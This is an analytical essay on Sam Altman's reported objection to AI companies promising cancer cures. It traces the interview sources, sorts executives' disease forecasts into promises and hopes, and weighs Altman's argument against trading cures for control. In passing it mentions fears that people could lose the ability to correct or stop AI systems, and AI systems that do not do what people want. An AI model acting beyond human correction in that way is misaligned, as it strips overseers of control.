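# Sam Altman's objection to AI companies promising to cure cancer

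## The interview and the people in the dispute

Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, dislikes hearing AI companies promise to cure cancer. He thinks AI's greater purpose is to give people more freedom, more room to create and more say over their own lives. He made the remark in a podcast interview that the press reported in early November 2026. The complaint is slightly odd, since he has expressed hope that AI will cure cancer and OpenAI is one of the companies that make such promises.

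Khabar Agency reported the remark on 4 November in *سام ألتمان يرفض وعود شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعلاج السرطان* (2026), an Arabic news report whose headline roughly means that Altman rejects AI companies' promises to cure cancer. According to the report, Altman told a podcaster that he does not favour the usual answers about AI, which deal only with lower costs or extraordinary medical feats. He said that material comfort is no real gain if people give up their ability to make their own decisions to get it, and that technology should give them more time and more chances to create and think without reducing their independence. He also warned that a few companies or individuals could end up holding most of AI's power, and thought that giving more people AI tools could prevent this.

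The agency paraphrases Altman throughout and prints neither his English wording nor the question he was asked. The question was presumably what good AI will do, since he dislikes the usual answers to it.

Reducing Altman's remark to a line about cancer omits two details. He used the word "only", so he was objecting to answers that stop at lower costs and cures, which is compatible with wanting both. He also mentioned cheaper goods in the same sentence as medical feats, so cancer was one example in a complaint about the general promise that AI will make everyone better off.

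### Which interview it was

Khabar Agency names the podcaster as Matthew Berman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI. But another Altman interview was in the news that day, with Raj Shamani, an Indian entrepreneur who hosts the long-form podcast *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani*. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits* (2026), which covered Altman's private life, had come out about an hour and a half before the Arabic report. A day later, TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covered a part of the same episode in which Altman described two ways AI could go badly wrong.

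The cancer remark could come from either the Berman or the Shamani interview. One report names Berman, and his interview certainly took place and touched on medicine. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* covered it on 22 October. The timing favours Shamani, because Khabar Agency published nearly two weeks after EconoTimes, on the day the Shamani interview was making headlines. Khabar Agency also credits its story to other, unnamed news agencies, so the Arabic text is at least one retelling removed from Altman, and a retelling can easily get a host's name wrong.

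Altman's warning about concentrated power does not help decide the matter, because he gives it in interview after interview. It appears in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (August 2026), a Chinese write-up of his conversation with the podcaster David Senra, and again in the Shamani episode.

The Berman interview is probably the source of the remark, though not by much. A named attribution should count for more than a coincidence of dates. Altman may also have said much the same thing to both men, as people on a round of interviews tend to do. The uncertainty mostly affects the remark's date, which could be late October or early November, and its context. If he made it to Berman, then he expressed hope for AI-discovered treatments and rejected curing cancer as an account of what AI is for in the same conversation.

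### What exactly he objects to

Someone who dislikes the promise to cure cancer could mean that it is exaggerated, that it fails to persuade people, or that it promotes the wrong purpose for AI. Each complaint can be true without the others. If an AI-designed cancer drug succeeded in large trials next year, the charge of exaggeration would be much weaker, but a person who thinks cures are the wrong purpose would have no reason to change their mind. A wildly exaggerated promise can also still persuade people.

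Altman's reported words give little support to the idea that he objects to exaggeration, although that is the most natural reading of the press coverage. Khabar Agency calls the promises exaggerated in its opening sentence, but this is the agency's own summary. In its account of the interview, Altman does not claim that cures are far off or that anyone has overstated the science. The article's language also softens as it goes on. In the headline Altman rejects the promises, in the opening sentence he criticises them, and in the account of the interview he merely does not favour a certain kind of answer.

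The agency ends its account with a debate in which Altman took no part. Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, expects advanced computing to make radical cures for cancer possible. The oncologist Sherene Loi is more reserved and thinks comprehensive treatments will have to wait until AI gets fundamentally better at reasoning independently and carrying out complex experiments. The agency attributes no forecast about medicine to Altman, although placing him next to Haas and Loi makes him appear to take a position on it.

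There is better evidence for the exaggeration reading elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, Altman told Berman he hopes AI can identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. He said the candidate would still need testing and review by the US drug regulator, so this is a much smaller claim than a cure. In August, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), a diary column in the British weekly The New World, had already accused him of an apparent U-turn on how soon AI would deliver world-changing health breakthroughs. Altman may well believe, then, that some of the promises go beyond what the science supports, but this has to be inferred from other occasions. He is also optimistic, linking his hope for a treatment to AI's progress on hard mathematics and expecting similar methods to produce new knowledge in biology, materials science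 and energy.

Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that Altman also complained about the industry's messaging in the Senra interview. He faulted it for dwelling on extinction and lost jobs while failing to explain what people stand to gain, and said he would frame AI around personal freedom and the chance to start small businesses. Freedom appears here as the better pitch. A suspicious reader could take his later remark as replacing one slogan with another, and the reported words don't rule that out. But Altman could sincerely believe that AI is for freedom and also have noticed that the promise to cure cancer isn't persuading people.

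The remaining objection is that the purpose is wrong, and nearly all of the paraphrased conversation is about this. Altman judges a benefit by whether people keep the power to decide for themselves, and he does not count comfort as a gain if they lose that power. His English statements from the preceding months fit this closely. In August, TechRadar quoted him in the headline *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. In September, he gave a more everyday version of the creative half in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), saying that would-be entrepreneurs with an idea but no technical skill, who used to be mocked, can now get their idea built. Because he had been saying this to different interviewers for months, a translator or sub-editor is unlikely to have invented it.

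Altman should therefore be held to his objection to the purpose. It is also the hardest objection to check, since no clinical trial or opinion poll could show that he is wrong about what AI ought to be for. Evidence can help assess the assumptions around it, such as whether anyone is asking people to give up control in return for cures, and whether AI in practice leaves them with more freedom or less.

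### The companies and their quarrel

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable general AI models. Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, after a career in start-ups and start-up investing, and has run it since 2019. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and did research in biology before leading research at OpenAI. He left to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021 and is its chief executive. Anthropic's main product is the AI model Claude.

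The largest medical promises rely on the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system could quickly do the work of many excellent biologists, a cure that looks decades away might come sooner. Altman is less uneasy about whether this can happen than about who would be in charge afterwards. The interview show Cheeky Pint (2026) highlighted that concern in the title *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, a few days before the cancer remark appeared in print.

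Altman and Anthropic were already at odds over how fast to develop AI. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that in early October Altman pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development. He argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them. A chief executive who asks the public to bear such risks has to say what the benefits are, and if he plays down the cures, he has to rely more on freedom and creativity to justify the risks.

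Whatever Altman meant by the promises of AI companies, the description also fits Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and second most prominent person, so the dispute over cancer is not simply between OpenAI and Anthropic. At a *Wall Street Journal* technology event, Brockman predicted that the huge medical advances people are still waiting for from AI would arrive within a year to a year and a half. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* reported this in early November, at almost the same time as Altman's remark.

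### The order of events

- **2025:** Altman writes that AI, given enough computing power, might work out how to cure cancer.
- **August 2026:** Amodei publishes a post that bears on the argument over cures and control; Altman's interview with Senra appears on the 23rd.
- **By 22 October 2026:** Altman's interview with Berman is out.
- **4 November 2026:** The Indian press covers Altman's interview with Shamani, and Khabar Agency reports the cancer remark.
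- **About 10 November 2026:** Amodei tells investors in a video that AI could cure cancer within a decade.

Amodei made his forecast in a video for potential investors in Anthropic's stock market flotation, and *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported it on 12 November along with doctors' objections. The forecast is the sort of promise Altman had complained about, but the video cannot have prompted his remark, which was in print by 4 November, whichever podcast it came from. Altman may have been thinking of Amodei's earlier statements or of OpenAI's own promises. In Khabar Agency's account, he names no company.

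## What AI companies have promised about disease, OpenAI included

Most of what the heads of AI companies have said about AI and disease is weaker than a promise, although newspapers tend to call any optimistic statement on the subject a promise. How much weaker matters for deciding whether Altman has contradicted himself.

Someone who promises a cure says that it will come, and deserves some blame if it doesn't. Someone who makes a conditional forecast is wrong only if the condition holds and the cure still fails to appear. A person who merely hopes for a cure can't really be wrong at all, though they can leave an audience expecting far more than their words support. The main statements, apart from Amodei's investor video, sort roughly like this:

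| Occasion | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Amodei | 50 to 100 years of medical progress | 5 to 10 years | "Powerful AI" exists | Conditional forecast |
| White House launch, January 2025 | Altman | AI will cure diseases at an unprecedented rate | None | AI keeps progressing | Close to a promise |
| Television interview, April 2025 | Hassabis | The end of disease is within reach | Maybe a decade or so | None | Hope |
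| Blog post, September 2025 | Altman | AI may work out how to cure cancer | None | AI stays on course; 10 gigawatts | Conditional forecast with a "maybe" |
| Groundbreaking, June 2026 | Altman | A data centre could be where cancer gets cured | None | None | Hope |
| Podcast, October 2026 | Altman | A candidate treatment for a major disease | A couple of years | None | Hope |
| Press event, November 2026 | Brockman | Significant strides in curing diseases | 12 to 18 months | None | Close to a promise |

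### The statements of 2024 and 2025

The oldest and most detailed forecast is Amodei's. *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he meant something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

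Amodei reasoned that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. Many of these discoveries come from the same few people, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about part of a bacterial immune system for 25 years, for example, before it became the gene-editing method CRISPR. Amodei concluded that the shortage was mostly of talent, and guessed that AI could make such discoveries come at least ten times as fast. At that speed, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments on cells and animals take time and some discoveries have to wait for others.

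He thought cuts of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases seemed possible, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. He also warned that everything in the essay could easily be wrong.

Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported this September that Amodei expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. His 2024 essay gave the same interval, but counted it from the arrival of powerful AI. If he thinks that has more or less happened, he has kept to his forecast, even though the deadline appears to have moved back. The forecast in his investor video falls within the same range.

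Altman made his boldest statement about disease on 21 January 2025, three months after Amodei's essay. He was at the White House with Donald Trump, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son to launch Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, his opening remarks were about jobs and building the technology in the United States. Trump then asked how AI would help against cancer and other diseases, and Altman made the statement in reply.

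Altman first suggested that the other two could say more. He then said he believed that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate" as the technology progresses. He said people would be amazed at how quickly it would cure one cancer and then another, and heart disease too, and called this "among the most important things this technology does". Ellison went further and described a personal cancer vaccine that robots could make in about 48 hours.

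Altman gave no date, so nobody can yet say he was wrong, but he didn't say "maybe" either. His only condition was that the technology progresses, which is a weak condition coming from the head of a company whose business is making it progress.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set the widest goal. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts protein structures. In April 2025 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that AI might cure all diseases "one day". When the interviewer asked about eliminating disease altogether, he said it was within reach, "Maybe within the next decade or so" (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* gives the same timeframe but uses "could" instead of "maybe".

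His more concrete claim was about designing drugs. He said this takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could perhaps cut the time to months or even weeks. Designing a drug comes well before showing that it works. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where Hassabis is applying AlphaFold, was still doing preclinical work on its cancer drugs and hoped to start trials in people by the end of the year.

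Altman's most quoted sentence about cancer comes from *Abundant Intelligence*, his September 2025 blog post about data centres: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Compute is computing power, which the industry measures by the electricity it draws, and ten gigawatts is about what ten large nuclear reactors produce. Altman made this possibility conditional on AI staying on its expected trajectory, and added that the ten gigawatts might instead provide customised tutoring for every student on earth. Too little compute would force a choice between the two, he wrote, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build".

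Altman wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that pace ten gigawatts would take ten weeks, although he expected it to take years to reach that pace. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* linked the post to a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, and Altman mentioned that more compute was the key to more revenue. The cure for cancer was therefore part of an argument for spending a lot of money. The Independent took the post to mean that AI could be close to curing cancer, which Altman had not written.

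Altman was more careful in a CNN interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, published in May 2026. They probably recorded it in autumn 2025, since he describes ChatGPT as almost three years old. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), Swisher reminds him of a forecast that AI would cure, or at least treat, most diseases by 2035. Altman settles for "Treat, mitigate, something like that" and adds that the subject is far outside his expertise, so he mostly has to rely on what biologists and drug companies tell him.

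Altman has invested heavily in Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to give people ten more years of good health. But he made no grand claims when Swisher asked him about the suspicion that OpenAI's health goals are just marketing. He guessed that health was among the three most common uses of ChatGPT, and said health was only one of the company's goals.

### OpenAI's statements of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Altman told Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, about a man with no expertise who had used ChatGPT to make a custom mRNA vaccine for his dog's cancer. TechRadar's *'A guy who was not an expert...used ChatGPT'* identified the man as Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur, and the dog as Rosie. Such a vaccine trains the immune system to attack a particular tumour.

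ChatGPT played a smaller part, by Conyngham's own account. He discussed treatments at length with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. He followed the chatbots' advice to have Rosie's genome sequenced, which cost him $3,000, and he used AlphaFold to study one of her mutated genes. ChatGPT also recommended a team at the University of New South Wales, whose RNA institute made the vaccine. The institute's director, Pall Thordarson, confirmed in Business Recorder's *One man, his dog, and ChatGPT* (2026) that Conyngham had used AI to design the mRNA sequence. But Grok produced the final design, according to Conyngham's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026).

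Rosie's biggest tumour shrank dramatically, but others responded less well and she needed another operation. The vaccine may not have caused the improvement, because she was also receiving a PD-1 inhibitor, an approved drug that helps the immune system recognise cancer cells. Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist who co-founded a biotech start-up, objected that nobody can tell whether the vaccine did anything, and The Decoder considered the PD-1 inhibitor the more likely explanation. Thordarson doesn't know for sure either. His colleague Martin Smith, who sequenced Rosie's genome, told reporters that "it's not that AI cured cancer", and Conyngham doesn't call it a cure. But Conyngham says a chatbot led him to the PD-1 inhibitor, so AI may have helped Rosie even if the vaccine didn't.

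Altman called the story amazing on X and thought it should be a company, but didn't mention the lack of evidence that the vaccine had worked. He was more balanced on the podcast, in that, as Mathrubhumi reported, he talked about AI's risks as well as its promise after telling the story. He made no forecast either time, but listeners who hear that an amateur made a cancer vaccine with a chatbot will probably make their own.

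On 1 June Altman attended the groundbreaking for The Barn, a data centre near Saline, Michigan, which OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) describes as a one-gigawatt campus. "This could very well turn into the site where cancer gets cured," he said, according to Bridge Michigan. The local television station Fox 2 reported that he also imagined the site tutoring hundreds of millions of students and serving millions of small businesses, and said that a gigawatt of AI "can do all those things".

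Eight months earlier, Altman had thought that ten gigawatts might be enough for AI to either cure cancer or provide tutoring. The new figure isn't necessarily absurd, since AI gets more efficient, but he probably never meant either number as an estimate.

By October his hopes were smaller and easier to check. In the Berman interview he hoped only for a drug candidate, a substance not yet shown to work in patients. According to EconoTimes, he thought the path from discovery to approval could improve without losing the protection safety tests provide, and he wanted some basic scientific findings to be public even when they had commercial value.

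Altman's hope is one of the few statements with a usable deadline, since a couple of years from October 2026 is late 2028. But it may be too easy to fulfill. Isomorphic Labs, a rival, already had cancer drugs in preclinical work in February, which on a generous reading fulfilled the hope before Altman expressed it. He presumably meant something more impressive, such as a general-purpose model finding a treatment largely by itself.

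Brockman's forecast in November was much less cautious. According to TechSpot, he admitted that cures had become "a trope in this field" but still expected "real delivery" and "significant strides". He also thought death might become a choice, but gave no date.

This statement is about as close to a promise as Altman's answer at the White House, because it comes from the president of a company that would do some of the work. It also has a deadline, somewhere between November 2027 and May 2028. It would still be hard to prove wrong, because the company president named no disease and almost any good laboratory result could count as a stride.

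### Was Altman mocking himself?

On 24 August, more than two months before the press reported the cancer remark, The New World accused Altman of a U-turn. Its column quoted the Senra interview, in which Altman ridiculed people in AI who offer the public cures and cheap goods in exchange for its autonomy. It then quoted Altman on ten gigawatts and cancer, calling him a "utopian entrepreneur" before revealing his name.

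The joke is partly fair. But the column attributes to Altman the claim that AI could be close to curing cancer, which was The Independent's reading of his post. It also presents the U-turn as one about timing, although his sentence about ten gigawatts gives no date. The column omits better evidence. Altman had said nothing as tentative as "maybe" at the White House, and his speech in Michigan was only twelve weeks old.

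Altman could reply that he had hedged. He did in the blog post, but the hedges weaken his argument. If AI only might cure cancer, then choosing between a cure and tutoring is not much of a dilemma, and there is less reason to "go build". Hedging would also excuse his rivals at least as well as it excuses him, since Amodei's essay is full of conditions and warnings.

A simpler explanation than a change of mind is that Altman makes bigger claims at launches and groundbreakings than in long interviews. If he said he had changed his mind, that would mean he lost faith in cures between 1 June and 23 August and recovered some of it by October. His claims also haven't shrunk steadily. He was already content with "treat" when he spoke to Swisher, and he returned to grander language in Michigan.

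A much better reply is that Altman objects to the bargain and has nothing against curing cancer. In the Senra interview he described people offering cures "in exchange for people giving up their autonomy", and anyone can want the cure but refuse that exchange. Most of what he has said about medicine fits this reply. In Michigan he mentioned small businesses alongside cancer, and he had told Swisher that health was one goal among several. He did give a purely medical answer at the White House, but Trump had asked him a medical question. The dog story fits best because it is about an amateur who gains abilities that used to belong to experts. Altman quoted Conyngham as saying that the chatbots gave him "the power of a research institute".

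This reply doesn't address Altman's use of cancer to sell data centres, which many people don't want to live beside. Bridge Michigan reports that Saline Township's officials voted against the rezoning needed for a data centre called The Barn, then settled a lawsuit in a way that let it go ahead. Trina Atwell, who lives next to the site, complained to Fox 2 about the noise and said that nobody had ever included the neighbours in anything. OpenAI says it partnered with the community, and the deal includes millions of dollars for farmland and fire services. Although a zoning dispute is far from handing over the future to a few companies, the community did give way on its original decision, and Altman talked about curing cancer at the celebration.

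The charge is therefore wrong about his support for the medical goal but partly fair about his salesmanship. He does not seem to have answered it. He has never publicly said that he changed his mind about cures, and his caution with Swisher and Berman was about the science, not his earlier statements. The strongest evidence in his favor is the "in exchange for" wording, which he used before anyone accused him and which The New World printed in the same column as the accusation.

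## The argument against offering cures in exchange for control

Altman told David Senra, in an interview released on 23 August 2026, that some people in AI are effectively offering the world a cure for every disease and very cheap goods in return for people's power over the future, "in the name of safety". A few people would then have huge wealth and power, while everyone else got "a pretty good everything". Altman thought this was a terrible sales pitch and acted it out as a speech to "dear peasants". In The New World's version, the peasants get a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment, but have to stop complaining. The speaker will make all the decisions about the future and asks them to "just trust us, we'll be better than dictators".

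The mention of safety supplies a motive, since people who only wanted to sell cures would have no obvious reason to take away anyone's autonomy. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026), Altman worries that people will lose the ability to correct or stop the AI systems that shape the future, and that those frightened of this will want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". In Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), his second fear is that trying to prevent this loss of control will concentrate power in a few companies, models or individuals. The people Altman describes may therefore sincerely want to protect the world, conclude that they should run it, and offer everyone else cures as compensation.

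When Senra asked Altman which use of AI interested him most, Altman himself chose scientific discovery and gave curing diseases as an example. In the transcript in iFeng's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he calls this even more important than using AI to automate other tasks.

### What he was probably answering

Amodei had published a post on X eight days earlier, on 15 August. Fortune (2026) reports that he was answering a critic who blamed his warnings for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the real problem was a crisis of trust, and that ordinary people had distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2026), Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said that most people think it is deceptive. He didn't believe an upbeat marketing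 campaign would help, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

He also accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet kept their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine. He committed to avoiding empty promises until there was something to show. He also had business reasons to care about trust, because Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that its backers expected to value the company at $2 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*.

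Altman named no company or executive in his remarks, as Free Press Journal points out. SiliconANGLE was almost certain that he meant Amodei, and The New World connected the remarks to the post. But Altman may not have seen the post when he spoke, because podcasters often record episodes more than eight days before releasing them.

The post is also an odd target for the "dear peasants" speech, because Amodei was ridiculing the same slogan about cancer and asked nobody to give up anything. The two men still disagree, however. Amodei thinks the public would be less distrustful if companies delivered the cure. In Altman's parody, the peasants already have the cure and still have good reason to complain, because nobody lets them decide anything. According to Free Press Journal, some commentators made a similar point against Altman, arguing that the public's unease has less to do with how companies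 communicate than with the bargain over risk and trust that they ask people to accept.

### The argument step by step

Without the jokes, Altman's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies will keep the strongest AI and make the important decisions about the future.
2. Everyone else will receive better health, material wealth and entertainment.
3. These benefits don't make up for losing a say in the future.
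4. The public should therefore refuse the offer.

Whether people should refuse also depends on whether the cures would arrive anyway. If they would, people lose nothing by refusing, and the argument is easy to make. But if the cures really depend on a few companies being in charge, refusing could lead to millions of deaths, and Altman has to show that a say in the future is worth that loss. He doesn't specify in his quoted remarks which situation he has in mind.

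### Would a few companies make the decisions?

A few companies could plausibly keep the strongest AI, and Amodei agrees that the technology tends to concentrate power. Ma reports that Amodei attributed this to scaling laws, the pattern that models improve as developers put more resources into them. This pattern favours whoever can spend the most. Altman told Senra that building computing capacity was becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history, which is some evidence for the same conclusion.

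Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, weaken the forecast a bit. Nearly all the major Chinese AI companies release their models this way. Their models are probably some months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, though SiliconANGLE considers them equally capable. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed but released two open-weight ones in 2025, while Anthropic had released none by the time of the interview. Amodei has replied to open-weight enthusiasts that such models merely shift power to the people with the most chips.

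A company can own the strongest AI without deciding everyone's future. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, but neither can decide by itself that a new model is safe to carry passengers. Similarly, a government could let three companies build superintelligence and keep the right to decide how they build, release and govern it. Altman can conclude that a few owners would become a few rulers only if he assumes that governments will fail to control the companies. This may well be true of superintelligence, since a company that had it might be able to outmanoeuvre any regulator. Altman would still need to argue for that assumption, and regulation is one of the things that could prevent companies from escaping government control.

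Altman has changed his mind about how likely AI is to concentrate power in a handful of people or companies. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to worry a lot about this, but now expected AI to make a great many people more capable. He added that his view might change again, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, and it evidently did within a year.

### Does a cure have to come with terms?

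Medicines don't normally come with political conditions. Americans didn't have to give up their votes to get the polio vaccine in 1955, and patients who take statins owe the manufacturer only the price. Altman seems to expect the same of future treatments. In the CNN transcript *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035*, he reasons that everybody gets old, so a treatment that added ten healthy years would have a mass market and capitalism would help make it cheap. High prices can also keep people from getting a drug, but a company doesn't need to run the world to sell one.

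A cure is also hard to take back. Once manufacturers know how to make a drug, patients depend on factories, patent holders and insurers for it, rather than on the AI model that found it. A company that wanted to hold on to power by supplying cures would have to keep discovering new ones.

One serious reason cures and restrictions might come together is that a model capable enough in biology to design treatments could probably also help someone design a dangerous virus. Amodei's post listed biological risks among the dangers that regulation should address, alongside hacking and AI systems that don't do what people want. If a model is that dangerous, it may be reasonable to let only vetted researchers use it. Cancer patients could accept this, because they need the treatments and have little use for the model itself.

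Such a restriction takes away access, meaning the ability to use a model, but not necessarily decision rights. Legislators could decide who counts as a vetted researcher, and a rejected applicant could appeal to a court. Altman's peasants lose both access and decision rights, which makes any restriction on dangerous models look like a step towards serfdom.

On the other hand, people who have lost their say may not be able to count on the promised benefits, which strengthens Altman's case. StationLM's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026) summarises the technology critic Tristan Harris's description of the "intelligence curse" on Sam Harris's podcast. The name comes from the "resource curse" of some oil states, where a government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens and so has less reason to educate or listen to them. If AI produced most of a country's income, its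 people could lose political influence in the same way. The curse isn't inevitable, since Norway remains a democracy despite its oil wealth, but Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil.

If Harris is right, people who accepted the offer would depend on the goodwill of a few companies for the next treatment. Altman could then object to the offer without proving that autonomy is worth more than health, because people without power might eventually lose both.

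### Does anyone make this offer?

Altman said that some people "effectively" make the offer, conceding that they don't put it that way themselves. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it warns about AI more than its rivals do, has kept powerful models from the public and forecasts spectacular cures. But its published material on control mostly conflicts with such an offer.

In his post, Amodei wanted rules that would "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies" while leaving room for open-weight models. He endorsed a regulator similar to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He also said that institutions such as courts can decentralise power, and that Anthropic had supported policies that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller rivals. He has often warned about the concentration of power, and Semafor's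 *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) lists this warning among the messages that critics blame for the public's hostility to AI.

Amodei's longest treatment of the subject is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay from 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei doubts that existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. He lists the actors who might use AI to seize power, with AI companies after several kinds of government, and admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of an AI company.

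Anthropic took a similar position in Claude's constitution, a document it published the same month to describe how the model should behave. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it also gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when people disagree about how to oversee Claude safely. Anthropic justifies this by citing its current legal responsibility for the model, and claims no special wisdom. Altman could fairly answer that this still leaves Anthropic in charge.

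The company's handling of its Mythos models gives him better evidence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the general public, chiefly because the model was good at hacking. In June, according to SiliconANGLE, Amodei warned that Mythos could do great damage to the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security in the wrong hands. About two months after the announcement, the company publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. The Stratechery article *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes both decisions and expresses sympathy for cynics who think such warnings are marketing.

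Anthropic restricted this release because a tool that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and the repairers benefit from a head start. The restriction on that generation of the model was also fairly short for ordinary users. It doesn't look like an attempt to keep the public in its place. But a private company decided who would get the model first, when everyone else could have a version of it, and what that version would refuse to do, and the public had no vote. OpenAI has also restricted releases, so Altman can't treat the practice as unique to Anthropic.

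Amodei came closest to the sales pitch in November. In a clip quoted in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), apparently from the video for investors, he predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be relics of the past in less than a decade. He then says that the company that "gets the risks right" will have "the license to operate", because society will trust it to build the benefits properly. Less than three months earlier, he had called the cancer line a cliché, and this was a grander version of it. He also combines safety, cures and trust in a company much as Altman had described. But society grants a licence and can revoke it, a power the peasants don't have.

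Some people outside the companies have proposed something closer to the exchange. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one international body should be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and that its member states should share the benefits. The plan combines a monopoly on the strongest AI, a safety motive and benefits for everyone else. But governments would run it, and some of them answer to voters. Altman has, or once had, some sympathy with public control. He told Swisher that in a well-functioning society OpenAI "would have been a government effort".

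Nobody prominent seems to hold the view as Altman stated it. He described a possible result of his rivals' policies as though it were their offer. That is unfair to Amodei, who has asked for outside limits on his own company. But the result is still possible, because well-meaning people can gather a great deal of power through a series of restrictions that each seem sensible.

### Why a well-treated person may still be unfree

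The most controversial step is the claim that good health and cheap goods don't make up for losing a say. The peasants in the parody seem to have little to complain about. They are rich and well entertained, they don't get cancer, and nobody threatens them.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains what is wrong with their situation. The reported interview doesn't mention Pettit, so the comparison is an outsider's interpretation of Altman's complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that people are free when nobody has the capacity to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis, without having to take their interests into account. He calls having this power over someone domination, whether or not it is used. His account differs from the common idea that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all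 day, but only because the master allows it, and he has no protection if the master's mood changes.

In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit takes an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife, Nora, and lets her do almost anything she wants. But nineteenth-century law and custom allow him to forbid nearly all of it, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree however indulgent Torvald is.

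The same reasoning applies to rulers who promise to be better than dictators. Even if they keep the promise for decades, their subjects still depend on their will. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi, compared this to being a pet. A dog by the fire may have a better life than a starving wolf, but even good owners have their dogs neutered, and the dog can't vote or go on strike. The reader concluded that depending on the benevolence of someone nobody can hold to account means a permanent loss of power.

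Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree. They have argued that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a slave whose master is almost certain never to interfere loses very little freedom. On their view, the peasants' freedom would depend on how reliable the companies are. But nobody can be very sure how the heads of a few companies, or their successors, will behave over a century with no one able to remove them, which limits how much this view helps the companies.

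Pettit's account also causes some difficulty for Altman, because it doesn't count all interference as domination. If citizens control the law and can contest it, a law that restricts them need not make them less free. A public regulator could therefore prevent the release of a dangerous model in a way that is compatible with freedom. A company that could withdraw its model at will would have a kind of power over its customers, even if it gave everyone a wonderful model. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman thinks that more government regulation would mean giving up liberty for safety, but on Pettit's account that depends on who controls the regulator.

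### The patient's reply

The argument looks very different to someone with a fatal disease. A woman with pancreatic cancer and six months to live may reasonably care more about a cure than about who governs AI in 2050. She could add that dead people have no autonomy, so she must survive to have the freedom Altman wants to protect. A healthy billionaire telling her not to give up her say in the future for too little might sound a little like the man addressing the peasants.

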